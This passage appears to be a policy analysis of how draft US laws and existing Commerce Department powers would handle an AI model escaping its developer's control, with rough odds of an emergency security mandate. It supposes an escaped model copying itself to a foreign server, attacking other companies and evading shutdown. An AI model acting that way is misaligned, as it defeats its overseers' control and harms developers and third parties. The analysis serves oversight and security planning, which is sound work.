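Lawmakers have prepared more for a model escaping its developer's control than for theft by spies. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft provide for such an escape. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report a loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

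The drafts have gaps, however. The Kill Switch Act excludes testing and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, covers only systems offered to other people. An unreleased model that escaped during a test could fall outside it for both reasons.

Under existing law, the Commerce Department could act fastest. If the copy reached a foreign server, officials could argue that the weights themselves had left the country, a stronger argument than they had in June. They could then restrict the model until the developer showed that it had contained the problem. An industry-wide rule would have to overcome Trump's dismissal of this sort of danger, and the July break-ins had still not led to a federal mandate after nearly five months.

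If the escaped model did no visible harm, the chance of an emergency security mandate would be about one in five. The chance would rise sharply if the copy attacked other companies and nobody could shut it down. These estimates are the least firm of the five because nobody knows how the public would react. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum essay, argues that people treat a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it means. Many voters would understand a fuel shortage immediately but might need persuading that a file on an unfamiliar server was dangerous. A mandate might also help against human thieves if it limited outgoing connections from the machines that hold the weights.
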